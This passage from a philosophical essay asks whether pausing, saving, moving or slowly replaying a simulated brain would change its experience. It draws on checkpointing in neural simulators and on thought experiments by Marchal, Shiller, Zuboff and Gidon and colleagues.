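so at each step a tenth of the voltage leaks away and the input is added to the rest. The neuron fires when v reaches 1. Let the input be 0.3 at every step, and let the neuron start from 0. The table compares an uninterrupted run with three runs that stop after step 2.

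| Step | No pause | Saved and reloaded | Voltage lost | World does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.3 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 1.0317, fires | 1.0317, fires | 0.57 | 0.4617 |
| 5 | | | 0.813 | 0.4155 |
| 6 | | | 1.0317, fires | 0.3740 |

If the technicians save the neuron's voltage, 0.57, and reload it, the neuron fires at step 4, as it would have without a pause. If they lose the voltage and restart the neuron from 0, it has to build up its charge again and fires at step 6, two steps late.

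In the last column, the technicians restore the voltage correctly, but input arrives for only four ticks of the outside world's clock, which keeps running while the neuron is paused. The neuron receives two ticks of input before the pause and misses the other two during it. With no input left after the restart, its voltage drains away and it never fires. An uninterrupted neuron whose input stopped after step 2 would have done the same, so the missed input made the difference, and the save was complete. Engineers face a similar problem with car brakes, which must respond on time as well as correctly.

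A save can also be incomplete even if every voltage in it is correct. Suppose the spike from step 4 takes three steps to travel to a second neuron, and the technicians save both neurons' voltages after step 5. The spike has then left the first neuron but not reached the second. If the save leaves out the spike, the second neuron will never receive it.

### What a complete save contains

Brain simulations often have to be stopped and restarted because they run for longer than a computing center allows. According to *CoreNEURON* (2019), simulations of how synapses change can take from a week to a month, while many centers stop a job after about 24 hours. CoreNEURON therefore saves its state, including any spikes that neurons have sent but that have not yet arrived, and continues from that state in a new job.

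A complete save of a simulated brain would need:

- the voltage in every part of every neuron, and how long each neuron must wait before it can fire again
- the strength of every synapse, and any trace of recent activity that will affect how it changes
- the concentrations of ions and other chemicals
- signals in transit between neurons
- the state of any random-number generator
- the time on the simulation's own clock
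- the simulated body and surroundings, if there are any.

A simulated brain would need its program as well as its saved state to restart. *Checkpointing*, part of the documentation for the simulator Arbor, advises programmers to save only what changes during a run, such as voltages, ion concentrations and "events in flight". Arbor rebuilds the cells and their connections from the user's description of the model, but it cannot check that the description is unchanged. If someone has edited it, the neurons will resume from the saved state under different rules.

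The simulation's clock must also be saved because programs often schedule signals by it. The simulator NEURON records the absolute time at which each pending signal is due. If a spike is due at 105 milliseconds and the restored clock starts again from 0, the spike will arrive much too late. The clock counts simulated time and stops during the pause, so it shows the same time after a year-long pause as it did before.

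Most simulations get random numbers from a generator that is itself a small computation, and its state is easy to overlook. A starting number, called the seed, fixes the whole series, and each draw moves the generator to a new state. To continue from the middle of a run, the technicians need the generator's current state, or the seed and the number of draws so far. The simulator Brian 2 restores the generator's state only if the user asks for it. By default, according to Brian 2's *restore function*, a restored simulation gets fresh random numbers and so takes a different course.

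NEST's *Store and restore a network simulation* demonstrates an incomplete save. The developers of NEST, another brain simulator, think complete saves would be "very difficult to implement". The demonstration runs a network of 2,500 neurons for one simulated second, then saves the voltages, the connections and their strengths, but not the spikes in transit. If the original network keeps running, it behaves somewhat differently from one rebuilt from the file. Rebuilding again with the same random seed gives identical spikes, and a different seed gives different ones. The lost spikes probably explain only part of the difference from the original, because the rebuilt network also restarts its sequence of random numbers.

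The safest course is to save everything. *SWIFT* (2023) describes an astrophysics program that writes all the information in memory to disk, not just the quantities that interest astronomers, so the files are as large as the memory the program uses. Programmers who select what to save can miss something. Before version 8.1, the neuron simulator NEURON did not save the states of its reaction-diffusion models, which track chemicals as they spread and react, so a user could restore every voltage correctly and still lose part of the simulated cell.

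Complete saves work in practice. Li (2026), in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, tested one on a network of 5,000 neurons and about 5 million synapses whose strengths could change. Three newly started copies of the program loaded the same save, and each computed the next 1,000 simulated seconds. Their results matched exactly in all 41 final sets of values and all 11 recorded stretches of activity. The Virtual Brain's *Continuing a region stochastic BOLD simulation* simulates a whole brain, with each region greatly simplified. The script runs 160,000 steps, saves the state, deletes the simulator, builds a new one and continues at step 160,001. The saved file includes the recent history of every region, because signals between regions take time to arrive. This is a weaker test than Li's because the script does not compare the result with an uninterrupted run.

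Nobody knows how large a complete save of a human brain emulation would be. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates that running an emulation would take anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail is needed. This is a problem for the doctor who builds the device, but a pause doesn't make it worse. If the emulation leaves out a chemical that matters, the patient loses it in the operation, and pausing loses nothing further as long as the save includes everything the device uses.

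### Saving the surroundings too

If the device controls a living body, technicians cannot save the patient's surroundings. The body needs care during the pause, and the world moves on. For a brain with a simulated body in a simulated room, they can save all three together. In *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a forum post inspired by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a mind and its environment form a single three-dimensional array of numbers. A simple rule updates the whole array at each step, and nothing enters from outside. The rule is then just

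s(t+1) = F(s(t)),

so the neuron's problem with a world that does not wait cannot arise. Restoring the array restores the room as well as the person in it, and every later state follows.

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, argues that a closed simulation of this kind could run arbitrarily slowly and nobody inside could detect it, because they can judge the passage of time only by other simulated events. A clock in the room would slow down as much as the people do. A pause is an extreme case of slowing, in which a single step takes a year.

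Current simulations rarely connect a brain to its surroundings this closely. Mineault found that most of the virtual fly demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the one in which a fly plays the game Beat Saber said that it hardly uses its visual input.

### Halting the clock, saving to storage and moving

The simplest way to pause the device is to halt the clock signal that triggers each step and leave the power on. The state stays in memory, and the computation continues when the signal returns. Some physical activity goes on during the pause, because ordinary memory chips store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so circuits have to refresh it many times a second. This refreshing preserves the stored bits but does not carry out any step of the computation.

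*SpiNNTools* (2018) describes software that stops and resumes simulations in place on SpiNNaker, a computer built to simulate networks of neurons. The run stops after a set number of cycles, and the user can extract recordings or alter the network before resuming. The proof applies only if the user alters nothing.

Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, so before switching the machine off, technicians must copy the computation's state to a disk or another medium that doesn't need power to keep it. Operators of large computers call this copy a checkpoint. According to *Optimizing Checkpoint-Restart Mechanisms for HPC with DMTCP in Containers at NERSC* (2024), a checkpoint includes the program's memory, the instructions it is executing and the status of its input and output.

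All parts of the copy must come from the same step. If the technicians copied half the neurons, let the simulation run for ten more steps and then copied the other half, the file would describe a state the brain was never in. When Li's software saves a simulation spread over several processors, it collects their states only after all of them have finished normally. It writes these states to a temporary file before replacing the previous save, so a failed run does not produce a new save.

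The technicians can also load the file on another machine. *CRIU* (Andrijauskas, Sfiligoi and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a tool that does this for ordinary Linux programs. The tool can save a running program to disk, along with its open files and network connections, so it can continue elsewhere. The original file remains after the move, so someone could load it twice.

Moving a brain simulation to different hardware can be harder. Arbor requires identical hardware, because ordinary processors and graphics processors arrange the saved data differently. NEURON's *BBSaveState* describes a more flexible tool, which NEURON's developers created for a large model of the neocortex. It can restore a save on a different number of processors.

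Even if the second machine can read the file, it may not follow exactly the same rule. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the sum of many inputs can depend on the order in which a machine adds them. The effect is usually tiny. Li ran a network of 139,255 neurons, wired according to a map of a fly's brain, on two different computers. The spikes were identical, and the final voltages differed by at most about 2 × 10^−16. But a neuron fires only if its voltage reaches a threshold, so a small difference can sometimes change whether it fires. Li warns that moving part of a simulation to a different kind of processor can alter later spikes.

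The neuron in the table shows the effect with a much larger error. If the second machine rounded the saved voltage from 0.57 to 0.6, the neuron would still fire at step 4. If it rounded the voltage to 0.5, the voltage would rise to 0.75 and then 0.975, and the neuron would fire at step 5. Technicians can avoid such errors by making the new machine imitate the old one's arithmetic digit for digit, which any universal machine can do according to the Church thesis.

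### From states to experience

The induction proves that the restored device passes through the same states and gives the same outputs as it would have without the pause. Any conclusion about experience needs a further premise that connects experience to those states. Salom proposes one called the "repetition theorem", which states that if a conscious physical system starts from the same state, receives the same stimuli and goes through the same physical changes twice, it has the same experience both times. Salom derives this theorem from the assumption that classical physics is enough to explain consciousness, and puts the word "proof" in quotation marks for theorems of this kind.

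Even if we accept the repetition theorem, it does not quite cover the patient's case, because a run with a year's gap is not physically identical to a run without one. Both runs go through the same states in the same order, but one stops for a year partway through. The rule F does not take that difference into account, but experience might still depend on it.

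## What a pause would do to experience

Marchal argues that experience does not depend on the pause if comp, which includes the Yes Doctor hypothesis, is true. He works out the consequences of comp in eight steps, most of them about teleportation. The second step introduces a one-year delay.

### The traveler's diary

In the first step, a machine in Brussels scans a traveler at or below the substitution level and destroys the original body. It sends the description by mail or radio to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds the traveler from local material. The traveler carries a diary, which the machines also destroy and rebuild. An observer who stays outside keeps a second diary. Marchal defines the "first person point of view" as the contents of the traveler's diary and the "third person point of view" as the contents of the observer's. So far, the two diaries agree that someone went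 from Brussels to Helsinki.

In the second step, the description is stored for a year before the machine in Helsinki uses it. The observer now records a long delay. The traveler steps out into a room without windows, remembering being in Brussels a moment ago, and writes the same entry as before. According to Marchal, the traveler's diary "will not and cannot mention" the delay.

This follows from the proof by induction, because a diary entry is one of the outputs that a pause leaves unchanged. A dated newspaper would be a different input, and a traveler who saw one would learn of the delay much as people learn that they have overslept.

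It is tempting to conclude that a pause does nothing to experience, but that conclusion combines three claims:

- *Nothing felt.* The patient has no experience during the pause.
- *No felt gap.* After the restart, the patient has no sense that time is missing.
- *Same sequel.* The patient's later experience is what it would have been without the pause.

The diary is good evidence that the patient feels no gap. Someone who felt that time was missing would normally be puzzled, and might look for a clock or ask what had happened. The restored state contains no trace of the pause, so nothing in it could produce these reactions. A critic could still suppose that the patient feels a gap but cannot think or say anything about it, though this would be the kind of failure of introspection that Chalmers finds so hard to believe in Joe's case.

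The diary has no entries for the year of the pause, but this is poor evidence that the patient felt nothing, since people also forget most of their dreams. If the patient did feel something, they could not have remembered it, because forming a memory would have changed the stored state. Computational functionalism does not settle the question either, because under it the right computation is sufficient for experience but may not be necessary. To conclude that the patient feels nothing, we need the further premise that this patient has experience only while the device is carrying out steps. Most functionalists would accept this premise, if only to avoid saying that a stored file is in pain.

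The claim that a pause leaves the patient's later experience unchanged depends on the hypothesis itself. The diary shows only that the patient's later *reports* will be the same, which we would expect even if the experience were different. The hypothesis implies that the experience will be the same too, but only if a device that stops for a year still counts as a "functionally correct" replacement. It does for Marchal, who ignores computation time when he compares machines. If a patient agreed to the operation only on condition that the device keep pace with a living brain, they accepted a narrower hypothesis, which does not cover the pause.

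*Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) gives another reason not to rely too much on matching diaries. Suppose a mind with a memory of only a few milliseconds could feel a constant pain for either one second or two. It could never tell moment *t* of the shorter pain from moment 2*t* of the longer one, yet two seconds of pain is surely worse than one.

For a digital mind, though, the example is ambiguous. The longer pain might take twice as many steps, in which case a functionalist can agree that it contains more pain. Or it might take the same steps at half the speed, and whether that is worse is what the two sides disagree about. So although the example shows that an experience can be worse without the subject being able to tell, it does not show that slowing or pausing a computation makes an experience worse.

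### A pause in the middle of a moment

The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Campero and colleagues quote, asks what would happen to an experience if someone paused the computation midway through it for 1,000 years. Would the experience stretch over all that time, or would the subject feel nothing in between?

Suppose the patient hears a note that lasts 100 milliseconds, and the device simulates those 100 milliseconds in 1,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds each. Technicians stop the device after step 500, and their successors restart it long afterwards. The pause may then fall inside a single felt moment. Most philosophers of time perception think that at any instant we are aware of a short stretch of time, called the *specious present*, which is why we can see a ball move instead of inferring that it has moved. Mogensen notes that estimates of its length are typically below one second.

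The answer to Shiller's question depends on what the experience belongs to.

| Experience belongs to | During the pause | After the restart | If nobody restarts the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state | Nothing, or one instant that lasts 1,000 years | The other 500 states bring their own experiences | The patient had half of the instants |
| The whole sequence | Nothing | The patient has heard the note | The patient did not hear this note, though perhaps a shorter one |
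| A stretch of physical time | Nothing, or a note that lasts 1,000 years | Perhaps two fragments, which the patient reports as one note | At most a fragment |

If experience belongs to each state, a state might go on producing experience for as long as the machine stores it. The patient would then experience state 500 for a thousand years. If the note were a stab of pain, pausing the device would be one of the cruelest things anyone could do, and the patient would resume with no memory of it. A defender can avoid this by holding that each state contributes its experience once, however long it is stored. That fits the rule F better, since F counts steps, not seconds. It also fits functionalism better, because on that view stored numbers have no mental character apart from what they would lead the system to do.

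On what Mogensen calls the retentionalist view, a very brief experience can represent an interval that has just passed, so even a single state could contain the hearing of a note. State 500 would represent the first 50 milliseconds of the note, and state 501 would represent the first 50.1 milliseconds. State 501 would not represent the thousand years since state 500, because the traces it draws on come from the note.

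If experience belongs to the whole sequence, the patient hears the note partly before the pause and partly a thousand years later, and hears nothing in between. An event can have gaps, as a five-day cricket match does when play stops each night. The awkward consequence is that whether the patient heard anything before the pause could depend on whether somebody restarts the simulation a thousand years later. The natural way to avoid this is to count the first 500 steps as a complete sequence of their own, sufficient for a note of 50 milliseconds. The restart then makes that short note the first half of a longer one.

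If experience belongs to a stretch of physical time, the pause might split the patient's experience of the note, stretch it or prevent it. The patient will still report one ordinary note, so this answer conflicts with the hypothesis unless the doctor has to copy timing too. O'Ritchie and Klein make a similar proposal, described by Campero and colleagues, that treats correct timing as part of the computing task. Campero and colleagues think the proposal departs from the wording of some definitions of computational functionalism but enriches the view and keeps its spirit.

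### Experience as an activity

Many people would answer Shiller by comparing experience to running. A runner frozen in mid-stride would stop running until thawed, rather than run slowly or for a very long time. In the same way, they would say, the patient has no experience while the device is frozen and carries on having it afterwards. This comparison provides the premise, which the diary could not, that experience is present only when the device is carrying out steps.

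The comparison is problematic at very short timescales. In a digital chip, the circuits settle shortly after each tick of the clock and then stay unchanged until the next one. If there is no experience while the state is unchanged, the patient's experience has a gap in every clock cycle, even when the device is working normally.

One could accept this. Mogensen considers the possibility that ordinary human experience also comes in separate bursts, with unconsciousness in between. We would not necessarily notice, because an experience of something continuous need not itself be continuous, just as an experience of a red, round patch is presumably not itself red or round. If each burst represents the interval just past, and the intervals overlap, then the bursts together represent time without gaps, even though there are gaps between them. Mogensen calls the idea conjectural and points out that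 experience could instead change in discrete steps without gaps, like a modern screen that holds each image until the next one replaces it. But his argument shows that we can't rule out gaps by introspection, which makes gaps in the device seem less alarming.

Alternatively, one could say that an activity can continue through short breaks. Both of a runner's feet leave the ground in every stride, but we still say the runner is running. How long a break must be before we say the running has stopped depends on why we are asking. That is harmless for running but harder to accept for pain, because we expect there to be a fact about whether the patient was in pain at noon on Tuesday, whatever anyone's reasons for asking.

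Perhaps we should expect this only down to a certain scale. A tune can be in a minor key without being in a minor key at a particular millisecond, because it takes several notes to establish a key. If an experience likewise consists of many steps, there are facts about which steps the device carried out and when, and about which experience they made up, but there may be no further fact about what the patient felt between two ticks. A thousand-year pause would then be a very long gap between ticks.

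A language model can already be paused in this way, whether or not it feels anything. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that the computation can stop indefinitely after any token, while the hardware does something else, and can in principle stop in the middle of one. It contrasts this with a cook boiling a pan or a mouse running from a cat, whose brains can't be paused mid-action. If they could be, the pan would boil over and the cat would catch the mouse. The paper suggests that we might one day call such machines conscious without applying all our concepts of temporal experience to them. This option is less attractive for the doctor's patient, who had ordinary temporal experience before the operation and is supposed to keep it.

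### Slow clocks and paper brains

Shiller also asked whether a machine's experiences would be periodic if its clock were so slow that it sat motionless for centuries between steps. At one tick per century, the patient's note would take 100,000 years. If experience is an activity, an outside observer could say that it occurs in brief moments a century apart. The patient would not notice the gaps, because no state contains a record of them.

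Slow computation challenges one common reason for believing in digital minds. Salom reports a widespread opinion that experience can arise from a computation's immense complexity combined with its delicate structure. This is easiest to believe of a fast supercomputer, but a closed simulation can run as slowly as one likes and doesn't need electronics. Salom describes a wooden mechanism that reads, flattens and redraws X's and O's in the sand, following instructions also written in the sand. On the assumptions he is examining, the system could contain people with experiences like ours if there were enough sand.

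A forum post by Vasco presents a similar argument from an online collection, led by Chris Percy, of arguments about digital consciousness. If computational functionalism is true, someone could in principle use pen and paper to work through the computation behind one second of your present experience. Even if this took a thousand years, it would produce one second of experience identical to yours.

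A thousand years is optimistic. At the lowest estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, 10^15 operations per second, a clerk doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of experience. Finishing in a thousand years would take about 32,000 clerks, working without sleep and dividing the work perfectly. At the highest estimate, 10^30, one clerk would need more than 10^22 years.

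Toby, a commenter on the post, asked why it would be odd for an experience to take a thousand years. He argued that if you traveled in a spaceship at close to the speed of light, people on Earth would find that every process in your brain had slowed down, but nobody would conclude that you had lost consciousness. Vasco replied that your brain would still run at its normal rate in the spaceship's own frame of reference. Computational functionalism implies something stronger, that a computation can be conscious no matter how slowly it runs by a clock right beside it. Vasco thinks the nearest real case is a brain preserved by freezing, which he does not think is conscious.

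Vasco is right about the physics, since everything on the spaceship slows down together while the clerk's desk clock keeps ordinary time. But the frozen brain is a poor comparison because it has stopped, and a functionalist can agree that a stopped brain feels nothing. The disputed case is a brain that keeps going through the right changes very slowly.

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, describes a brain simulated slowly on paper. Every year a publisher issues a multi-volume atlas that records the state of each neuron in a single brain. To prepare each edition, the editors take last year's from the library and work out what every neuron would do next. Over the decades the atlas goes through the same changes as a living brain, with each step causing the next through the editors' work. Shiller thinks it plausible that the atlas is not conscious,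 and most readers will agree.

### Steps in scattered places

The atlas keeps its steps in order, and each edition depends on the last. Zuboff's 1981 short story *The Story of a Brain* imagines removing conditions like these one by one. Scientists keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and use electrodes to give it pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman stumbles, and his arm falls into the bath and splits the brain in two. The brain would take two months to heal, and one of the scientists remarks that "he won't know about the waiting; but we sure will!" Marchal's two diaries differ in much the same way.

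The scientists are too impatient to wait. They consider connecting the halves with wires, but signals would take longer to cross than before. So they fit each half with a cartridge that delivers, at the right moments, the impulses it would have received from the other. The halves can now be in different laboratories and even run on different days. At each step, a colleague called Cassander objects that they may be discarding something essential, such as the closeness of the halves, the causal connection between them or their synchronization. The others ask how these changes could make any difference to the neurons.

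Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and its own keeper. One keeper, Spoilar, reasons that one neuron of each type could stand in for all the others, and then that it would need to fire only once. But neurons of every type are already firing in anybody's head, so every possible experience would exist whatever the keepers did. Spoilar could then no longer trust the experiences that had taught people about neurons. Spoilar concludes that physiology undermines itself unless Cassander is at least partly right.

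A functionalist who accepts the patient's pause does not have to accept every step that Zuboff's scientists take. Their cartridges break the causal connection between the two halves of the brain, because each half then responds to a program that would play the same impulses whatever the other half did. A pause leaves causation intact, because the stored state 500, together with the inputs, still produces state 501, however late. The two halves of a simulated brain could even run on alternate days. Technicians could compute one step of the left half on Monday and the same step of the right half on Tuesday, and then pass the signals across before computing the next step of either. Each half would still respond to the other, though very slowly.

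Distance can be treated in the same way. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, the forum post inspired by Egan's *Permutation City*, imagines storing each frame of a simulated mind on a separate hard drive and moving the drives to different countries, then to different galaxies. The post's author finds it hard to believe that something so scattered could be conscious, but also hard to say why distance should matter when the frames were already separate. These frames come from a recording, so none of them produces the next, and recordings raise separate problems. If a computer in one galaxy instead calculated a step and sent the result to a computer in another galaxy to calculate the next, the scattering would amount to a series of long pauses while the results travelled.

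Some functionalists may want to reject even this. Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it and builds a new frozen brain from different atoms, in the state the old one would have reached a moment later. The machine then does the same to the new brain, and so on, so there is a pause and a complete change of material after every step. Shiller's intuition is that the series would not be conscious, because brains made of different matter do not belong to one mind. He proposes that consciousness may require the same physical parts to play the same roles over time and to bring about their own changes, instead of being updated by something else.

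If Shiller is right, the patient should ask how the technicians plan to carry out the pause. Halting the clock leaves every part of the state in the same memory cells, so the device satisfies Shiller's requirements as well as it did while running. Loading the save into another machine puts the state into different hardware. The length of the pause doesn't matter in either case. As Shiller points out, ordinary computers may already fail both requirements, since they move data around in memory and rely on a processor to change it. That would be a reason for the patient to refuse the operation or ask for different hardware, but not to fear the pause in particular.

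### The universal dovetailer

Marchal's most extreme case is a program he calls the *universal dovetailer*, which runs every possible program. It has to run them "by little pieces," as Marchal puts it, rather than one after another, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of those in advance.

There are many ways to arrange this. In a simple one, the machine numbers all the programs and works in stages, and at stage *n* it carries out one more step of each of programs 1 to *n*. If each number stands for one step of the program with that number, the machine's work begins

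1; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3; 1, 2, 3, 4; ...

Every program gets as many steps as it needs, but it has to wait longer and longer for them. Program 1 takes its 100th step at the start of stage 100. The machine then takes one step of each of the other 99 programs before returning to it, so 100 steps of machine time separate program 1's 100th and 101st steps. In general, the time between step *k* of program *p* and its next step is

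*p* + *k* − 1

steps of machine time, which grows without limit as *k* increases. By the end of stage *n*, the machine has devoted only 2/(*n* + 1) of its work to program 1. After stage 999 that is 0.2 percent, and the share goes on falling toward zero.

If the patient's device were program 1 and the 100-millisecond note began at once, the note's 1,000 steps would be spread over about half a million steps of machine time. If the device were program 1,000,000, they would be spread over about a billion. A realistic program number would be far larger, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra binary digit. Even a program a thousand binary digits long could be numbered around 10^301, and there would be at least that many machine steps between its first step and its second.

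The patient's diary would be the same however many pauses there were, because the proof by induction holds for any number of them. Ordinary computers also pause programs briefly when they switch between several of them many times a second.

Marchal needs the dovetailer because, if delays make no difference to the first person, every version of a person that the dovetailer ever computes is an equally good candidate for that person's future, however late it appears. In an earlier step, he has the traveler rebuilt in two cities, with a delay in only one, and argues that the delay cannot affect the traveler's chances of ending up in either. He then uses the dovetailer to conclude that physics depends on computation.

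The important inference for the patient's question is that if one pause is harmless, any number are. This is sound for states, but for experience it holds only if each pause removes nothing at all. If every pause removed an unnoticeable amount of experience, a million might be fatal even though one was harmless, just as many unnoticeable changes of shade can lead from red to blue. Marchal's wording, taken literally, allows this possibility because it excludes only changes that the patient would be aware of. A computational functionalist can rule it out by arguing that a pause changes nothing in the computation and so removes no experience.

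The dovetailer is also hard to accept because, if it ran forever, it would produce every experience that any program can produce, including every possible agony. Many people would rather give up computational functionalism than believe that. But this problem has little to do with pauses, because a machine that ran all the programs at full speed on separate processors would produce the same experiences.

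### Refutation or offended intuition

The critic argues from these cases that computational functionalism is false, because it implies that the right marks on paper would amount to a conscious experience, and they would not. The argument is valid, so a functionalist must reject one of its premises.

The bolder reply is to accept that the paper calculation is conscious. The usual defense is that modern physics is also full of weird results. Vasco's post argues that functionalists can't use this defense consistently if they dismiss panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, for being weird. Functionalists often do dismiss it for that reason.

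This is a fair demand, and to meet it functionalists need a reason to distrust *this* intuition in particular. They have one, because we recognize minds by how they respond to us, and we can only recognize responses at roughly our own speed. A climbing bean looks inert, but in a time-lapse film it seems to grope for a pole. The bean is presumably not conscious, so the film shows how strongly our sense that something has a mind depends on how fast it moves. A calculation that takes millions of years to answer "hello" would seem lifeless to us whether or not it was conscious.

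Toby argues more directly from a hypothetical case in which your brain never existed and a calculation on paper produced all your thoughts and remarks. Toby finds it harder to believe that there would have been no conscious *you* than that the paper was conscious. This argument will persuade only people who already think the calculation would contain your thoughts.

The critic's best response is that a simulation on paper is still only ink, however fast the pens move. Vasco makes the same complaint about electronics. He says a digital computer does nothing but simple logical operations, and he does not see how any set of them could be conscious. But nobody can see how a set of neurons could be conscious either, as Chalmers said in reply to Block. We do know that a set of neurons can be conscious, at least in us, and we don't know this about ink. That is a reason to doubt that minds could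 exist on paper, but it is far from proof that they couldn't.

Shiller favors the more cautious reply, which is to tighten the conditions for carrying out a computation so that computational functionalism doesn't have this consequence. He surveys possible conditions, all of which require a system's parts to be physically integrated, and shows that they would exclude the atlas and other bizarre cases. He acknowledges that there is little evidence for any of these conditions. Introspection can't help, because human brains presumably satisfy whatever the true conditions are. The testimony of the strange systems can't help either, because it would be the same whichever conditions were true. That leaves simplicity and other general virtues of theories, along with our intuitions about cases, though Shiller says it is unclear why we should trust those intuitions.

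Mogensen attacks a different part of the functionalist's reasoning. People often argue that because a Turing machine has nothing that corresponds to elapsed time, time cannot matter to a mind that is a computation. He thinks this mistakes a well-known limitation of the model for a discovery about minds. Experience unfolds in time, so we should presume that a theory without time in it is incomplete. Defenders of computational theories agree that the bare model is incomplete, and they add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. These assumptions help to predict when a person will answer a question. But the model's incompleteness doesn't settle whether the timing of these operations also affects what the person feels.

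So the strange cases do not refute computational functionalism, though they show what a consistent functionalist has to accept or explain away. They are a poor guide to the patient's decision because most of them change several things at once. The atlas, for example, is slow, but it is also made of paper and needs editors. Anyone who thinks it feels nothing because it is a shelf of books would think the same if robots printed a new edition every millisecond. To test the pause alone, we should keep the patient's own device and change only the interval between two ticks of its clock, from a nanosecond to a second, a year and a thousand years. Its parts, stored state and next step remain the same. A critic who accepts that the device is conscious at a nanosecond but denies it at a thousand years must hold that physical time matters in its own right.

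## Recordings, replays and idle machinery

However long a pause lasts, the saved state still produces the next one when the device restarts. Technicians could break that link without changing a single state. Suppose they run the device once and keep a record, r(t), of its state at every step. On a second run they stop the device at each step, wipe its memory and load the next state from the record. Instead of F, the device now follows the rule

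s(t+1) = r(t+1),

in which neither the present state nor the input plays any part. This is a *replay*. Someone who listed the states of the two runs would write the same list twice.

The difference between a working device and a replay appears when something disturbs the device. The simulated neuron, for example, reaches 0.57 at step 2 and fires at step 4. If someone resets its voltage to 0 at step 2, the working neuron fires two steps late. In a replay it still fires at step 4, because the recorded voltage for that step is 1.0317.

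Pausing the device after every step would not turn its run into a replay, provided the device computes each new state from the previous one. The technicians would break that connection only by taking the next state from an older run.

A replayed device still computes if implementing a computation requires only a matching series of states. If the device must also have been able to respond to other inputs, it computes at most a constant function, which gives the same result for every input. A single run can't show which rule a machine follows. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, gives the example of two programs, one of which applies "or" to a pair of registers and the other "and". If both registers hold the same value, the results are identical even though the programs are different.

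Computational functionalists therefore have a reason to treat the replay differently from the original run. That reason alone doesn't justify calling the replay unconscious, because they don't have to hold that experience requires the right computation. Those who do call it unconscious must accept that two runs with exactly the same states can differ in experience.

### Replaying a living brain

Neuroscientists can already replay the activity of a single cell. A voltage clamp is an amplifier that injects current into a neuron to hold its voltage at a chosen value. Experimenters have used one to play a recorded impulse back into a giant nerve cell of a squid, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) update Zuboff's story by imagining the same thing done to a whole human brain.

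A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while researchers record every impulse of every neuron. The researchers then proceed in three stages:

1. *Replay.* They clamp every neuron and force it to repeat its recorded impulses, overriding whatever signals arrive from other neurons. The motor neurons fire as well, so the participant presses the button again.
2. *Disconnection.* They use light to shut the receptors at every synapse, having first made the receptors light-sensitive. No neuron can now affect another, but all of them fire as before, because the clamps never relied on the connections.
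3. *Scattering.* Surgeons cut out the visual cortex and keep it alive, first leaving it in place and then carrying it away. Further cuts eventually leave single neurons in different places, each firing on schedule.

Pressing the button doesn't show whether the participant sees green at any stage, because the clamps are moving the finger. If the participant sees green at the first stage, it is hard to deny that they do at the later ones, since those stages don't change any impulses. The result is an experience spread over scattered cells. Anyone who says the participant doesn't see green at the first stage has to accept that the same firing in the same neurons can occur with and without experience, which is awkward for neuroscientists who think firing causes experience.

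Gidon and colleagues find that several theories give no reason to think consciousness is lost at any stage. Lamme's theory, for example, emphasizes feedback between areas of the cortex, but the replay reproduces all the firing that the feedback would have caused. Theories that tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field would predict a loss at the third stage, when surgery changes the field. Integrated information theory, which concerns cause and effect inside a system, predicts a loss at the first stage.

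Computational functionalists can also say no at the first stage without adding a new condition. Pylyshyn's experiment with chips changed the brain's material but preserved the effects its parts had on one another. The replay removes those effects, though the material stays the same. Someone who thinks the effects are what matters should expect the two experiments to turn out differently.

Gidon and colleagues ask why a brain under replay should fail to produce experience, when a heart would still pump blood if researchers replayed the recorded activity of every cell in it. A functionalist can reply that pumping is something a heart does to blood, whereas experience depends on what the parts of a brain do to each other. This reply is consistent, but it restates functionalism without giving independent support for it.

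The question could matter in medicine. If experience requires neurons to influence one another, a visual implant that controlled more and more of a blind patient's cortex would eventually start to reduce the patient's visual experience. The patient's reports might not reveal the loss, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way.

Shiller's brain transducer, a machine that dismantles one frozen brain and builds the next, falls between a working brain and a replay. It bases each new brain on the last, so altering a frozen brain on its way in would change the brain that came out, and the counterfactual structure survives. But the frozen neurons do nothing to each other, because the machine makes all the changes. A warehouse that delivered a series of frozen brains built in advance from a recording would be producing a replay, and an onlooker who saw only the brains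 going past could not tell it from the transducer. If Shiller is right to doubt that even the transducer's series would be conscious, counterfactual structure is not enough when something outside the brain supplies it.

### A clamp that never acts

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) turned the first stage into a computer simulation to challenge computational functionalism. Their artificial subject has five cortical neurons and two input nodes. Green light switches on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on at most one node, and only one cortical neuron fires. The network stands in for whatever computation the reader thinks is enough for consciousness, since nobody supposes that five neurons see green.

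They recorded the network's response to green light and replayed it with simulated voltage clamps. A clamp compares a neuron's voltage with the recorded value and injects current only if the two differ. When the subject saw nothing, the clamps supplied all the missing input. When it saw red, they supplied only what the second node would have provided. When it saw green, they injected no current, and the neurons drove one another as they would have without the clamps.

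With the clamps on, however, the network would have given its response to green even if the light had been red. The three neuroscientists call such a device a "counterfactual eraser", because it removes what the network would have done in other circumstances without changing what it actually does. If consciousness depends on computation, and computation depends on those alternatives, then switching on a clamp that never acts could change or abolish an experience. They think this counts against computational functionalism.

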